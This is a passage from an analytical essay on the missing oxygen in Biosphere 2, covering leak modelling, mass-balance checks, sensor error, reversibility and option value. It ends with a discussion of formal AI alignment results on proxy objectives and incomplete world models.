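| 27 January 1993 | about 17.5% | Oxygen additions continued, with the cause still unknown |
| January 1994 | | Severinghaus and colleagues published the explanation |

The hypothesis about the concrete is hard to date. Broecker places it "many months" after the tests of the soil air, and Taber MacCallum did not list it among the leading theories in his message of 27 January 1993. MacCallum later drilled the cores from inside the building, probably before the crew left that September. If so, the diagnosis came between 16 and 24 months after closure, and at least a year after the decline had been recorded.

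The managers could act without a diagnosis because adding oxygen would help regardless of why it was falling. They needed only the current level and its trend. In January 1992, oxygen was at 18 per cent and falling by about 0.7 percentage points a month. At that rate it would have reached 14.5 per cent in five months, but it took twelve because the loss slowed in spring. Without knowing the cause of the loss, nobody could say whether the slower rate would last, so the diagnosis mattered more for planning than for the rescue.

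Managers chose to wait a long time, and Broecker's *Et tu, O2?* describes them as torn between keeping the building sealed and protecting the crew's health. A blood test may have made waiting easier. An increase in red blood cells is an early sign that the body is adapting to thin air, and Nelson and colleagues report that examinations had found no such increase in the crew by September 1992. Anyone who used that blood count as a proxy for the crew's condition would have seen little reason to hurry.

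### How a leak flattens a slow decline

Dempster worked out how the same loss of oxygen would have looked in a leakier building. His model is a single equation:

dC/dt = (Ca − C)r + f(t)

C is the concentration of a gas inside the enclosure, Ca is its concentration outside, and t is time. The exchange rate r is the fraction of the enclosed air that outside air replaces per day. The last term, f(t), is the combined effect of everything inside that adds or removes the gas, and is negative for a net loss. The leak moves the inside concentration towards the outside one, and does so faster when the difference between them is larger.

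If nothing inside affects the gas, f(t) is zero and the gap closes exponentially from its starting value, C₀:

C = Ca − (Ca − C₀)e^(−rt)

At a leak rate of 1 per cent a day, about 37 per cent of the gap remains after 100 days.

Dempster first solved the equation for f(t), using the slope of the measured oxygen curve and a leak rate r of 0.000274 per day (10 per cent a year). He then kept f(t) the same and calculated the oxygen curve for six other leak rates, from zero to 10 per cent a day. Two of these, 1.9 and 10 per cent a day, were the lowest and highest rates for the Biomass Production Chamber at NASA's Kennedy Space Center.

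If internal processes remove oxygen at a steady L ppm a day, the concentration inside falls until the leak brings in oxygen as fast as it disappears. At that point (Ca − C)r = L, so the gap between the outside and inside concentrations is L/r. The table sets L to 140 ppm a day, Biosphere 2's average loss.

| Leak rate | Time scale, 1/r | Gap after 475 days (percentage points) | Final gap, L/r (percentage points) |
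|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 10 years | 6.2 | 51 |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 1% a day | 100 days | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.9% a day | 53 days | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10% a day | 10 days | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A final gap of 51 points is impossible, since air contains only 21 per cent oxygen. At 10 per cent a year, in other words, the leak could never have balanced a loss of this size, and oxygen would have kept falling until something else stopped it. (The true internal loss was slightly more than 140 ppm a day, because that average is what remained after the leak had brought some oxygen in. The readings imply that it brought in about half a percentage point over the 475 days.)

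With a leak of 1 per cent a day, a sensor accurate to 0.1 percentage points would still easily register the decline, as a gap of 1.4 points. Dempster concludes that such a leak would have hidden the decline, and the Biosphere Foundation states that the team would never have detected it in a less tightly sealed building. Taken literally, both claims are too strong for a leak of this size.

However, the real loss varied with the seasons, which makes Dempster's claim more convincing. Putting the rates implied by the three main readings into his equation, with a leak of 1 per cent a day, gives about 19.2 per cent oxygen in January 1992, 19.9 per cent that September and 19.6 per cent in January 1993. The actual levels were 18, 16 and 14.4 per cent. Operators of the leakier building would have seen oxygen dip in the first winter, partly recover by the end of summer, and dip less in the second winter,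 with no sign that the shortfall was growing. They already expected carbon dioxide to follow a seasonal cycle, and could easily have taken this for another one.

With a leak rate of 10 per cent a day, oxygen would have stayed within about a quarter of a percentage point of the outside level. An operator who knew the leak rate could in principle still calculate the oxygen loss by multiplying the difference between the inside and outside levels by that rate. But an error of 0.1 percentage points in the oxygen reading would change the result by 100 ppm a day, when the loss itself was 140 ppm a day. Dempster adds that the leak rate may vary, and that a sensor near an inward leak would partly measure outside air.

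### What a leak gives the crew

The same leak, at 1 per cent a day, would have kept the crew well, because outside air would have replaced the missing oxygen at an average of about 25 kilograms a day, without any need for tank trucks. But if the concrete had not absorbed carbon dioxide, a surplus of 140 ppm a day would have made the concentration level off about 14,000 ppm above the outside level. That is higher than the point where MacCallum thought health problems begin, though faster plant growth would have lowered it somewhat.

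For a project meant to prepare for life beyond Earth, this protection would have been misleading, because there is no oxygen outside a lunar base to leak in. A habitat could pass a two-year test in a leaky chamber on Earth with its respiration well above its photosynthesis the whole time, and then run out of oxygen on the Moon, where leaks would make the shortage worse by letting air escape.

Most sealed chambers leak at rates that would hide such a fault. Air expands when it warms or becomes more humid, or when the barometric pressure outside falls. In a rigid container, this pushes air out through any gaps, and the reverse changes draw outside air in. Dempster concludes that an enclosure at ordinary pressure needs special design to leak less than a few per cent a day, however carefully its builders seal the joints. Biosphere 2 had two "lungs", large chambers with flexible rubber membranes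 that rose and fell as the air expanded and contracted. They kept the pressure difference across the walls below 8 pascals, less than a ten-thousandth of atmospheric pressure.

A leak hides slow changes more than fast ones. A leak with a time scale of 100 days barely affects a daily cycle but greatly reduces any change that builds up over a year. The designers of an earlier, leakier facility could therefore have recorded the daily rise and fall of carbon dioxide very well without knowing that the soil was slowly using up the oxygen.

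### Why carbon dioxide could not reveal the imbalance

The crew and managers of Biosphere 2 watched carbon dioxide closely. According to *Out of Control*, the graph for a partly cloudy day had a small blip for each passing cloud, because photosynthesis slowed in the shade. But nobody could tell from the graph whether photosynthesis and respiration were in balance.

Control engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from the available measurements. Let P be the rate of photosynthesis, R the rate of respiration, and A the rate at which concrete or anything else absorbs carbon dioxide. Leaving out the small leak, and counting the scrubber as part of A, the two gases change as follows:

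dCO2/dt = R − P − A

dO2/dt = P − R

Measuring carbon dioxide alone gives one equation with three unknowns: the rates of respiration, photosynthesis and absorption by other processes. A steady level could mean that respiration equals photosynthesis and nothing else is absorbing the gas, or that respiration is much higher and something else is absorbing the whole surplus. Broecker estimates that respiration in Biosphere 2 used about 30 per cent more oxygen each day than photosynthesis produced. A more precise carbon dioxide sensor would not have separated the three rates, because it would still have measured only their combined effect.

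Adding the two equations removes both biological rates:

d(CO2 + O2)/dt = −A

If photosynthesis and respiration are the only processes at work, the sum of oxygen and carbon dioxide stays constant, however fast either process runs. A drift in the sum means that some other process is adding or removing one of the gases. This check can therefore detect a loss of carbon dioxide to concrete even if nobody suspects the concrete.

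The readings were good enough for this check within four months. By January 1992, oxygen had fallen by about 29,000 ppm. Carbon dioxide had risen by about 2,100 ppm, based on the December average, and the scrubber had removed up to 9,450 ppm. That left more than 17,000 ppm unaccounted for, well over half the oxygen lost. Even if the oxygen reading had been off by a percentage point, thousands of ppm would still have been missing. Allen had evidently noticed the discrepancy by May.

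The team could not tell from the sum which process was missing. If minerals such as reduced iron had been taking up oxygen at a rate M, the oxygen equation would be P − R − M, and the sum would drift by −(A + M). The same drift could come from absorbed carbon dioxide, rust or both, and the team was still considering these rival theories a year later. To distinguish them, the team needed other evidence, which came from carbon isotopes and concrete cores.

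Engel and Odum avoided the ambiguity by assuming that only living things consumed oxygen, which was reasonable by the time they wrote. They could then separate photosynthesis from respiration, because photosynthesis stops at night and the fall in oxygen gives the respiration rate directly.

The check also assumes that respiration releases one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it uses. If the organic matter in the soil had needed 1.1 molecules of oxygen for each atom of carbon, the 65,000 ppm of oxygen lost by January 1993 would have produced about 59,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. That error of 6,000 ppm is small beside the 49,000 ppm that were missing, but a sink a tenth the size of the actual one could have gone unnoticed until somebody measured the ratio.

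Researchers were developing the same method for the whole planet around this time. Burning fossil fuel uses oxygen, growing plants release it, and sea water absorbs carbon dioxide without releasing any, so researchers can measure both gases to separate uptake by plants from uptake by the ocean. Keeling (1993) explains that measurements of atmospheric oxygen can help determine how much carbon ecosystems on land are storing, and where. Broecker reports that oxygen fell by about 2 ppm a year between 1989 and 1994, only two thirds of the drop expected from fossil fuel use. He concludes that the world's vegetation and soils must have gained carbon overall despite deforestation. As in Biosphere 2, the accounts revealed a missing process, but this time they did not make clear where it was happening or why.

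### Noisy sensors and missing baselines

Changes in oxygen are harder to measure than changes in carbon dioxide because air contains so much more oxygen. A daily change of 600 ppm is half of the carbon dioxide when its concentration is 1,200 ppm, but only about 0.3 per cent of the oxygen. Outdoor oxygen falls by 2 ppm a year, and Ralph Keeling perfected a technique sensitive enough to detect this only in the late 1980s.

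This limited what Engel and Odum could learn from the readings of early 1995. They discarded 17 per cent of the data and also excluded any calculated absorption rate above 4 or below -4 grams per square metre per hour. Even so, the standard deviation in January, a measure of scatter, was 1.9 grams, nearly four times the average. Some rates were negative, and Engel and Odum could not tell whether the concrete and other chalky materials had released carbon dioxide or the sensors were wrong.

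The carbon dioxide sensors were not very good either. *High quality, continuous measurements of CO2 in Biosphere 2* (Rosenthal, Farnsworth and colleagues, 1999) reports that the system used from 1991 to 1994 relied mainly on industrial sensors with a range of 0 to 3,000 ppm and a stated accuracy of 10 per cent of full scale, or 300 ppm. Staff calibrated the sensors by hand every three months, and the readings could drift by several hundred ppm between calibrations. The highest published readings, such as 3,700 ppm in December 1991, were beyond the sensors' range, so they must have come from another instrument or from extrapolation. The paper concludes that the historical record "remains uncertain".

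An error of 300 ppm in carbon dioxide is about half the usual daily swing, so it could badly distort an estimate of how much the plants absorbed on a particular day. But it hardly matters for the oxygen deficit, which grew to 65,000 ppm while the carbon dioxide error stayed in the hundreds. A fault that accumulates eventually exceeds the error of a poor instrument, provided that someone recalibrates the instrument from time to time and no leak erases the accumulated change.

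Accounts of the baseline data conflict. *Out of Control* states that the team carefully measured the carbon in the air, soil, plants and ocean before closure, and that the crew weighed every harvest. But Engel and Odum had no direct data on soil organic matter, soil respiration or the efficiency of photosynthesis when they calibrated their models of the separate biomes. They also lacked records of when the scrubber ran and how much it removed, although Nelson and colleagues had a total for the first winter. At least some of the data probably existed but did not reach the modellers.

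Microbes could cause the problem by consuming less than 1 per cent of the soil's carbon, so a soil survey would have needed extraordinary precision to reveal it. A mass balance is useful only if the missing amount is larger than the errors in measuring the stores. The imbalance was much easier to find in the air, because the air was a small store and fairly well mixed.

### Looking for a fault that nobody has listed

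Designers usually choose sensors for the hazards they already expect. Laboratory analysis found about 130 trace gases in Biosphere 2's air, but the continuous monitors covered only the few that the builders had chosen in advance, such as carbon monoxide, ammonia, ozone and methane. These monitors can catch a sudden rise in a known poison, but occasional broad tests have a better chance of finding a slow change in something that nobody chose to monitor.

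A mass balance is also useful when the fault is unknown, because chemical reactions do not create or destroy atoms. A team can track carbon, oxygen and nitrogen without a complete list of the reactions that might move them, but it needs to record its own interventions. If nobody had known how much carbon dioxide the scrubber had removed, that amount would have seemed to be part of the unexplained loss.

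Stored samples let investigators test ideas that nobody had when the experiment began. Biosphere 2's concrete happened to work as such a sample, because its carbonated layer thickens as it absorbs carbon dioxide. A core drilled in 1993 therefore reflected the total absorbed since construction, and the concrete outside served as an unplanned control. According to *Out of Control*, the crew also kept dried leaf clippings, whose carbon isotopes let them trace some of the carbon's movement. Setting aside a piece of every building material before closure would have cost very little.

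Independent instruments help separate a real change from a faulty reading. Dempster's team measured the leak rate in two ways. They used the lungs to hold the air at about 125 pascals above the outside pressure and timed how fast the lungs deflated over several weeks. Flow through a small hole varies with the square root of the pressure difference, so at 8 pascals the building would leak about a quarter as fast. They also released inert gases (sulphur hexafluoride, helium and krypton) and measured their dilution over periods from a few months to nearly a year. Both methods gave a leak of less than 10 per cent a year, equivalent to a single hole 19 millimetres across. Their agreement is good evidence because they depend on different assumptions, the square-root rule for the pressure test and well-mixed air for the tracer test.

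Columbia University, which took over Biosphere 2 after the second crew, installed a much better system for measuring carbon dioxide. Rosenthal and colleagues describe analysers that were checked automatically against five reference gases about every two and a half hours and generally drifted by less than 1 ppm between checks. The computers stored the raw signal as well as the processed values, which saved weeks of data when an electrical fault corrupted one channel.

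The team could also seal off the rainforest or the desert with plastic curtains for one to three days, which helped narrow down the source of a change. In one test, the rainforest curtains leaked 4.9 per cent of the air an hour, but the leak accounted for less than 5 per cent of the measured change in carbon dioxide because the plants and soil were changing the level so quickly. By then, the team's equation for the carbon dioxide in each biome had separate terms for leakage and concrete. They could include the concrete term because Severinghaus had already discovered concrete's effect.

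Outsiders found it, and the project's secrecy made their work harder. Before Allen showed Broecker the oxygen graph in the restaurant, he checked that nobody at the nearby tables was looking. Allen's deputy, Margaret Augustine, later asked Broecker to sign an agreement with a $20,000 penalty for revealing secrets. Broecker, who was working unpaid, refused. The project asked Severinghaus three times to sign, and he also refused.

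It is hard to say how much the secrecy delayed an explanation for the missing oxygen. *Out of Control* mentions fresh concrete among the speculations but does not date the idea. If someone inside the project raised it early, the delay came from not testing it, since a first check needed only a drill and a bottle of dye. If nobody did, a wider audience might have helped. MacCallum's message to the discussion group came sixteen months after closure. A civil engineer who heard in early 1992 that carbon dioxide was disappearing in a new building full of bare concrete might well have guessed that the concrete was absorbing it.

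## Reversibility: which actions could be undone

By 1994 the managers of Biosphere 2 knew that the missing carbon was in the concrete, but they had no way to get it back. The concrete had turned carbon dioxide into calcium carbonate, which releases the gas when heated to about 950 °C. The designers had installed a furnace for this reaction, but they meant it for the calcium carbonate from their scrubber, a solid that the crew could store and move. The carbonate in the concrete was part of the walls and floors of an occupied building, which nobody could heat to 950 °C. It formed a layer about a centimetre deep, and *Biosphere 2 engineering design* (Dempster 1999) gives the exposed area as 15,800 square metres.

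An action is reversible to the extent that someone can restore the earlier state. The cost, the time needed and who can do it can differ widely, even between two actions that involve the same chemistry. Who can do it matters particularly in a sealed habitat, because the people inside have only what is already there, while people outside can have supplies delivered.

| Change | How to undo it | Cost and time | Who could do it |
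|---|---|---|---|
| Plants cut and stored dry | Spread the clippings on soil and wet them | Some labour; days to weeks | The crew |
| Carbon dioxide stored as limestone | Heat the limestone to 950 °C | Electricity and a working furnace; weeks | The crew |
| Oxygen lost from the air | Add oxygen from tanks | Truckloads of oxygen; under three weeks | Managers outside |
| Species extinct inside | Bring in new stock | A breach of closure; months or years to re-establish | People outside |
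| Soil rich in organic matter | Dig it out, replace it and replant | A long delay and the loss of the existing plants | Workers, with no crew living on the harvest |
| Carbonated concrete | No practical way | | Nobody |

The times are rough estimates, except the one for oxygen. Some controls were much easier to reverse than their effects. For example, the crew could shut off the desert's water in a moment, but that would not have removed the shrubs that had already smothered the succulents.

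The extinctions were local, and lost species could be reintroduced because they still lived outside. Allen and colleagues write that the team expected significant losses for the first few years or even decades. The designers accepted these losses in advance and included surplus species to protect the system, instead of planning to restore lost ones. A crew on Mars would have to carry seeds or frozen stock to be able to reintroduce species. They also could not simply walk outside, as the crew in Arizona could.

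### Carbon stored as clippings and as limestone

*Out of Control* reports that the crew cut and dried plants in the dark months and stored the clippings underground. When they wanted more carbon dioxide in the air, they hauled tons of clippings back up, spread them on the soil as mulch and wetted them. Bacteria then broke down the clippings and released the gas. Crew member Linda Leigh thought of the stored carbon as money in an account, to be spent on the long days of the following summer.

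This simple method stored a lot of carbon. About 45 per cent of dry plant matter is carbon, so 1,000 kilograms of dry clippings contained enough to raise carbon dioxide by about 6,700 ppm. About 2,600 kilograms would have held as much carbon as the scrubber removed over the two years.

The scrubber worked in two steps. First, it blew air through a falling spray of sodium hydroxide solution, which absorbed carbon dioxide and became sodium carbonate:

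2 NaOH + CO2 → Na2CO3 + H2O

Adding lime (calcium oxide) then produced solid limestone and restored the sodium hydroxide for reuse:

Na2CO3 + CaO + H2O → CaCO3 + 2 NaOH

The furnace was supposed to complete the cycle by releasing the gas and restoring the lime:

CaCO3 → CaO + CO2

The sodium hydroxide and the water cancel out over the first two steps, which leaves lime combining with carbon dioxide to form limestone. The furnace reverses this reaction, so in theory the cycle consumed only energy. The designers planned to run the scrubber in winter and the furnace in summer.

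Even in winter the scrubber could only slow a rise in carbon dioxide. Nelson and colleagues say it could lower the concentration by about 100 ppm per day of operation, and Taber MacCallum, who designed it, says 100 to 200 ppm. On a cloudy day the concentration could rise by 300 to 400 ppm.

According to Dempster, the furnace's heating elements failed and nobody carried out the summer half of the cycle, so none of the stored gas returned to the air during the two-year closure. In January 1993, after the first summer, MacCallum still described the annual cycle of storage and release as something the crew could do. Dempster does not date the failure, so MacCallum may have been expecting a first attempt in the summer of 1993.

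Over two winters the scrubber captured about 98,000 moles of carbon dioxide, which makes 9,800 kilograms of limestone. Heating and splitting that much limestone takes roughly 8,000 kilowatt-hours in an ideal furnace, about half of the electricity that Biosphere 2 used in a day. The process was reversible in principle and needed little energy to reverse, but one component made it one-way. As a result, it also used up about 5,500 kilograms of lime that the furnace should have restored.

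The failure also removed a way to restore some of the lost oxygen. When clippings rot, they use about as much oxygen as the plants released while growing them, so the cycle produces little or no net oxygen. Heating limestone uses no oxygen. If the furnace had returned all 98,000 moles of carbon dioxide and plants had absorbed it, the plants would have added about 1.75 percentage points of oxygen to the air, over a quarter of the loss by January 1993.

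In practice, the bare concrete would have absorbed some of the returned gas first. Dempster estimates the concrete's total uptake at on the order of 600,000 moles, six times the scrubber's and about twice what the oxygen record implies for January 1993. The estimate may be rough, or it may include gas that the concrete absorbed later in the mission or before closure. On either figure, most of the lost carbon was in the concrete and could not be recovered with a furnace.

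### Oxygen from outside

The managers began adding pure oxygen on 13 January 1993, 475 days after closure, and finished on day 494. By 27 January they had raised the oxygen level from 14.4 to about 17.5 per cent, which required between 6,000 and 7,000 kilograms. Meadows mentions in a later column that a fleet of trucks brought it.

Adding oxygen restored the crew's air but not the system, because the carbon stayed in the concrete and the soil went on consuming oxygen faster than the plants produced it. At the average rate of loss, an increase of 3.1 percentage points would last a little over seven months, and the managers added oxygen again in August.

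A space habitat could not have oxygen delivered by truck, as Biosphere 2 did. A lunar crew could reverse a similar loss of oxygen only with what they had stored beforehand or could extract from local materials. Anyone designing a lunar base from Biosphere 2's record would therefore have to count the thousands of kilograms of delivered oxygen as part of the life-support system, even though it came from outside during the emergency.

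### The second mission as a correction

The first crew left Biosphere 2 in September 1993 and the second entered the following March, which gave the managers five and a half months to correct the design. The obvious target was the farm soil, which *The agricultural biome of Biosphere 2* (Marino, 1999) identifies as the largest single source of carbon dioxide and the largest sink for oxygen.

Replacing the soil would have been hard to undo, because it would have destroyed two years of plant growth. H. T. Odum, who assessed the system after 26 months, thought it was heading towards balance. Allen and colleagues quote his judgement that soil respiration was gradually declining and that plant production would eventually match it. Replacing the soil would have made it impossible to find out whether he was right. Adding more oxygen, if the crew needed it, would have left the managers free to replace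 the soil later.

Dempster writes that between the missions the managers substantially maintained the closure of the air, water, soils and living things, and modified some of the technical systems. The best-documented change is a set of lamps over the farm, which added about 5 moles of photons per square metre per day. In December 1991, the outdoor light came to only 7 to 8 moles after losses in the glass and frame, so the lamps would have increased the farm's midwinter light by more than half.

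It is doubtful that anyone sealed the concrete. A short web post, 1440's *Exposed concrete led to oxygen depletion within Biosphere 2*, says it was sealed before the second mission but gives no method or source. The engineering paper by Dempster, the project's director of systems engineering until 1994, mentions the lamps but no coating. Covering 15,800 square metres would have been a large job, and most coatings give off vapours that are unwelcome in a sealed building.

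Later evidence also suggests that any sealing was incomplete. Engel and Odum calculated that something was still absorbing carbon dioxide in early 1995, at an average rate close to the first mission's, although their data were too noisy to prove it. Around the same time, The Christian Science Monitor's *Arizona's Biosphere Tries to Move From Theme Park to Science Lab* reported that Bruno Marino, by then the science director, suspected soil microbes and also wanted to consider the concrete. If his predecessors had recently coated the concrete to fix the problem, he would presumably have discussed the result.

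The second mission went better. Seven people lived inside from 6 March to 17 September 1994, and nobody had to add oxygen. Marino reports markedly higher crop yields than in the first mission and attributes the increase partly to experience and improvements. He also reports a diet of 2,200 to 2,400 calories a day, compared with 1,800 to 2,200 in the first mission.

The second mission's food supply is good evidence of a successful correction, but its oxygen level is not, because the mission lasted only 195 days. In that time, oxygen would have fallen by about 1.6 percentage points at the first mission's summer rate of loss, or 2.7 at its average rate. Starting from normal air, the crew would have finished with more than 18 per cent oxygen even if the managers had changed nothing. In the first mission, oxygen had fallen to that level within four months, and the crew went another year before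 any was added.

A winter would have tested the system, and there is reason to doubt that it would have passed. During the first mission, Biosphere 2 absorbed as much carbon dioxide as it released when outdoor light reached about 25 moles per square metre per day, but December 1991 averaged 16.8. The new lamps covered only the farm, about a quarter of the planted and flooded area. Averaged over the whole building, they would have closed roughly a third of that gap. Declining soil respiration, larger plants or a sunnier winter would have had to make up the rest.

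The readings from January and February 1995 do not settle this, because Engel and Odum's paper gives conflicting figures. Its summary lists respiration at 25 grams of oxygen per square metre per day and photosynthesis at 23, so oxygen would still have been falling. The hourly rates in the body of the paper convert to about 23 for respiration and 26 for photosynthesis, so oxygen would have been rising.

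No later crew could repeat the experiment. According to Allen and colleagues, who had designed the original project and resented what became of it, new managers ended the second mission, and Columbia University then dismantled the farm and altered the building. The leak rate rose to between 1 and 2 per cent a day, about fifty times its former level, according to a separate engineering paper. For research on slow changes in the air, giving up the seal was probably the least reversible decision, and it removed the means of learning whether the corrections had worked.

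### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Two papers established the idea independently in 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, showed that when the benefits are uncertain and a natural area can't be restored after development, the prospect of learning more counts against developing it now, even for someone with no dislike of risk. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry, showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose irreversible actions too often.

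Suppose an action yields 10 with probability 0.8 and −30 otherwise. Its expected value is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

A planner who compares this with doing nothing will go ahead, since 2 is more than 0. But suppose the planner can wait and find out whether the action is safe, and that the delay reduces the yield of a safe action from 10 to 8. Acting only if it proves safe is worth:

0.8 × 8 = 6.4

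The option value is the difference, 4.4. The planner who went ahead at once had the probabilities and yields right but mistakenly left waiting off the list of actions.

Now suppose the planner can undo the action for a total loss of 3, but only after detecting the fault in time, which happens with probability q. Acting now is then worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [q × (−3) + (1 − q) × (−30)] = 2 + 5.4q

If q is 0, acting now is worth 2, the same as for an action that nobody can undo, so reversibility adds no value without detection. If q is 1, acting now is worth 7.4, which is better than waiting, because the planner gets the full yield of 10 when the action is safe and loses little when it is not. Acting now and waiting are worth the same when q is about 0.81.

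The oxygen loss in Biosphere 2 was close to the favourable case, because sensors recorded it within months and the managers could reverse it at a bearable cost. The chance of detecting the loss of carbon dioxide to the concrete was effectively zero for at least the first year, because nobody was looking there. Earlier discovery would have allowed the managers to coat the remaining concrete surfaces, but not to recover the carbon dioxide already absorbed.

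The calculation assumes that undoing the action works. If it works only with probability s, acting now is worth 2 + 5.4qs. With q and s both at 0.9, that is 6.37, slightly less than waiting. The scrubber's designers presumably assumed that s was near 1 for the furnace, but it was 0 for two years. An estimate of reversibility comes from the same world model as the rest of the plan and can be wrong in the same way, which is also a problem for proposals to penalize AI systems for irreversible changes. The remedy is to test the reversal early, on a small amount. The designers could have started by heating a few kilograms of limestone in the first autumn, though a short test would not show whether the heating elements would fail after long use.

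False alarms also reduce the value of reversibility. Suppose the planner catches every real fault but undoes one safe action in ten by mistake, losing 3 instead of gaining 10. These mistakes lower the average value by 0.8 × 0.1 × 13 = 1.04, from 7.4 to 6.36, which makes acting now slightly worse than waiting.

### When waiting costs too much or teaches nothing

In the example, waiting takes away 2 of the 10 units that a safe action would have earned. Waiting would still be better than an irreversible action until the delay took away 7.5 units, but only because the possible loss is as large as 30. With a possible loss of 5, acting at once would be worth 7, more than the 6.4 from waiting. Most decisions in a closed habitat are like this, with a possible loss small enough that acting at once is better. A crew that investigated every pruning or change of crop before acting would have gone hungry,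 and the managers of Biosphere 2 would have been foolish to delay the oxygen trucks until they had found where the oxygen was going.

Waiting also has no option value unless the planner learns something in the meantime. Suppose that a trial reveals a dangerous fault with probability d, and that the planner goes ahead whenever the trial finds nothing. The plan is then worth:

0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 30 = 0.4 + 6d

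A trial that can't reveal the fault leaves the planner with 0.4, which is worse than acting immediately. But waiting beats an irreversible action once d exceeds about 0.27, a threshold that even a mediocre trial can meet.

The short or sunny trials in the small Test Module had a d close to zero for the oxygen loss. Some other faults, such as the spread of the ants, might not have appeared in any small chamber. Delaying the main project to repeat such trials would have cost money, and the designers would have learned little about either problem.

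A full-scale trial can still be reversible if it excludes anything irreplaceable. According to Meadows, scientists had advised the company to study the sealed building for a year before putting people in, but the company's publicity depended on the crew, and it ignored the advice. The eight crew members exhaled about 2 kilograms of carbon a day, between 2 and 9 per cent of the carbon passing through the air, so the balance of gases would have been much the same without them. If somebody had kept the crops growing, oxygen would probably have fallen to about 16 per cent by the end of that year with nobody living inside.

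## What formal work says about optimizing with an incomplete model

An optimizer can go wrong because its objective omits something that people value or because its world model omits a process that affects the outcome. Much of the theoretical work on AI concerns the first problem, but the oxygen loss in Biosphere 2 was chiefly an example of the second. The designers already wanted breathable air and had oxygen sensors running from the first day. A year-long trial without people would have corrected their world model without changing their objective.

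Some notation helps distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong world model. Let M(a) be the outcome the world model predicts for an action a, and T(a) the outcome that actually results. Let U be the value people place on an outcome, and Ũ the proxy the optimizer uses as its score. The optimizer chooses the action that maximizes Ũ(M(a)), but the value people get is U(T(a)). The objective is wrong if Ũ differs from U, and the world model is wrong if M differs from T.

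The householder who sealed her windows had both faults. Her objective, the lowest heating bill, gave no weight to dry walls, and her model wrongly predicted that the walls would stay dry. If she had corrected only one fault, she would still have sealed every gap, because she would either not have foreseen the moisture or not have cared about it.

Biosphere 2 offers only weak examples of an incomplete objective. The crew planted morning glories to turn carbon dioxide into oxygen, and the vines overran the crops. But the crew cared about the crops and had failed to predict how far the vines would spread, so even this was mainly a prediction error.

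### An objective that omits something people value

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes a common error as "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared AI objectives with contracts, which also fail to cover every circumstance. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when such an omission does serious harm. Their main example was a system that recommends posts and videos, with an objective that counts advertising revenue and engagement but leaves out the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community.

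In the model, L attributes describe the state of the world, s, and people want more of each. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 rules out states that would need too many resources, and C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. A robot receives a proxy that increases with J < L of the attributes and ignores the rest. It changes the world step by step, approaching the highest proxy score that the constraint allows.

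Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lower bound there. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, put the freed resources into one the objective includes, and score higher.

How much this matters depends on what people lose at the lower bound. Suppose 9 units of resources produce three goods, and the true value is the sum of the square roots of their amounts. The optimizer's proxy counts only the first two goods. The table follows the optimizer from a starting point of 1, 1 and 7 units. The last column shows the true value if logarithms replace the square roots. A proxy that counts only the first two goods leads to the same end point in that case.

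| Each counted good | Omitted good | Proxy (roots) | True value (roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.77 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | falls without limit |

The proxy rises all the way down the table, but the true value peaks at the even split. With square roots, fully optimizing the proxy gives a true value of 4.24 instead of 5.20, a tolerable loss of 18 per cent. From a bad enough start, it would even be an improvement. If all 9 units had started in one of the counted goods, for example, the true value would have risen from 3 to 4.24.

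With logarithms, the harm has no limit. Cutting the omitted good from 0.01 units to 0.0001 lowers the true value from about −1.6 to −6.2 and raises the sum of the two counted logarithms by only about 0.002. An optimizer that maximizes only that sum will still make the cut.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions for unlimited harm. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for its loss to outweigh any gain elsewhere. The square-root example fails the second condition, since large enough gains in the other goods can outweigh having none of the third. The loss of one coral species from Biosphere 2 was probably limited in this way. Oxygen is closer to the logarithmic case, because no amount of extra food makes up for air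 that people cannot breathe.

The assumption that C increases with every attribute is questionable, because it implies that giving up an omitted good always frees resources for the others. Crops produce food and oxygen in the same reaction, so an optimizer told only to grow more food would tend to add oxygen to the air as well. The theorem also describes the end of optimization and does not establish how soon the harm begins.

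Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable agent to make its objective safe. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed score that depends only on outcomes. They prove a lower bound on I, the amount of information about people's real preferences that the score must contain:

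I ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the highest chance that the agent can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value people would get if the agent maximized an arbitrary score. The formula divides by p because any one safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designer must in effect supply a list of about 1/p alternatives.

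How worrying the bound is depends on the numbers put into it. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary score yields 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is easy. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by arguing that, for a realistic coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, whereas real preferences presumably lie somewhere in between.

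In this theory, an agent that acts at random does little harm, and one that understands its environment better can do more because it finds more extreme ways to raise a faulty score. In Biosphere 2, by contrast, understanding the environment better would have prevented the harm. So anyone who wants to make an optimizer safer by improving its world model first needs to be fairly confident that its objective is right.

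### The optimizer's curse

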